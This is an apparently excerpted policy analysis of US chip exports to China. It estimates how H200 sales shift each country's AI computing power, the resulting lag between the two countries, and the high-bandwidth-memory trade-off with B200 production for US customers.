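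Cyber operations also run on data-centre chips, though not necessarily the attacker's own. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude, its AI model, to attack about 30 organizations. A count of chips in China would not include the ones that ran Claude.

An attacker with an open-weight model need not depend on a US company and may need very few chips. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at about $1,000 each. Renting an H200 cost roughly $4 an hour at the end of 2025, so $1,000 would pay for an eight-chip server for about 31 hours. Even a small criminal group can afford one such attack, though a state with more chips could prepare more of them at once.

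In its November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security justifies limiting access to large amounts of computing power by citing weapons development, cyber-espionage, disinformation and the theft of algorithms. Training a new model for these purposes may well require a large cluster, but using an existing model often does not. A chip count is therefore most relevant to military uses that depend on the very best models or on enormous volumes of data.

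### The value of one more chip

The same chip matters more to a country that has few. IFP estimates that the January 2026 rule could allow exports of up to a million chips to China, nearly all H200s, and that these would provide about four times the computing power China could produce itself that year. In 8-bit arithmetic, an H200 counts as one H100, so a million would increase China's 1.8 million H100-equivalents by 56 per cent and the United States' roughly 14.4 million by 7 per cent. By the lag formula, the chips would move China forward by about two months and the United States by about nine days.

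This reasoning assumes that chips are what the buyer lacks. If a data centre is short of electricity or engineers, extra chips add much less. The evidence on how badly China wanted the H200 is mixed. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million of the chips by January 2026, but NVIDIA halted production in March because Beijing had not yet approved the imports.

### What an export displaces

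Exports to China can also reduce the number of chips available to other buyers. IFP calculates that each H200 made for China costs US customers 1.7 times its processing power in lost production of the B200. Both chips use the same type of HBM, with six stacks in the H200 and eight in the B200, so the memory for one H200 could have gone into three-quarters of a B200:

0.75 × 4,500 = 3,375 trillion 8-bit operations a second lost, compared with 1,979 trillion gained

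The ratio of the two is 1.7. The loss in memory bandwidth is smaller, because three-quarters of a B200 has 6 terabytes a second and an H200 has 4.8, a ratio of 1.25.

The estimate assumes that the supply of this memory is fixed, and IFP describes its figures as the maximum possible trade-off. If memory makers could produce half of the extra stacks on top of their normal output, the US loss would fall to about 0.85 times the Chinese gain. The loss and gain would be equal if about 59 per cent of the stacks came out of B200 production. If supply were fixed but a quarter of the B200s would have gone to other countries, the US loss would be about 1.3 times the Chinese gain.

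There is good evidence that memory was scarce. All three major suppliers said they had sold their whole output for 2026, and one of them, Micron, could meet only half to two-thirds of demand. When NVIDIA stopped making H200s in March, it reportedly used the freed manufacturing capacity for its newer Rubin chips. But making an extra B200 also requires a processor and packaging, which were scarce too, so spare memory alone might not have been enough. Suppliers also agree on volumes 6 to 12 months ahead, which makes quick changes difficult.

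In December 2025, before IFP published its estimate, NVIDIA said that licensed H200 sales to China would not affect its ability to supply US customers. This claim is more plausible for chips it had already made. NVIDIA reportedly had 700,000 unsold H200s at the time, and IFP finds only weak public evidence that exporting existing stock would deprive US buyers. Licence applicants must certify that their exports will not delay US orders or divert manufacturing capacity, but outsiders cannot check this without NVIDIA's private data on orders and prices.

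Even if the full ratio of 1.7 is right, the displaced chips affect the gap between the two countries less than the exported ones do. Suppose NVIDIA made a million new H200s for China and US customers lost 1.7 million H100-equivalents as a result. US computing power would fall from 8 times China's to about 4.5 times, and the lag in the formula would fall by about two and a half months. China's gain would account for roughly two of those months, and the US loss for only about half a month.
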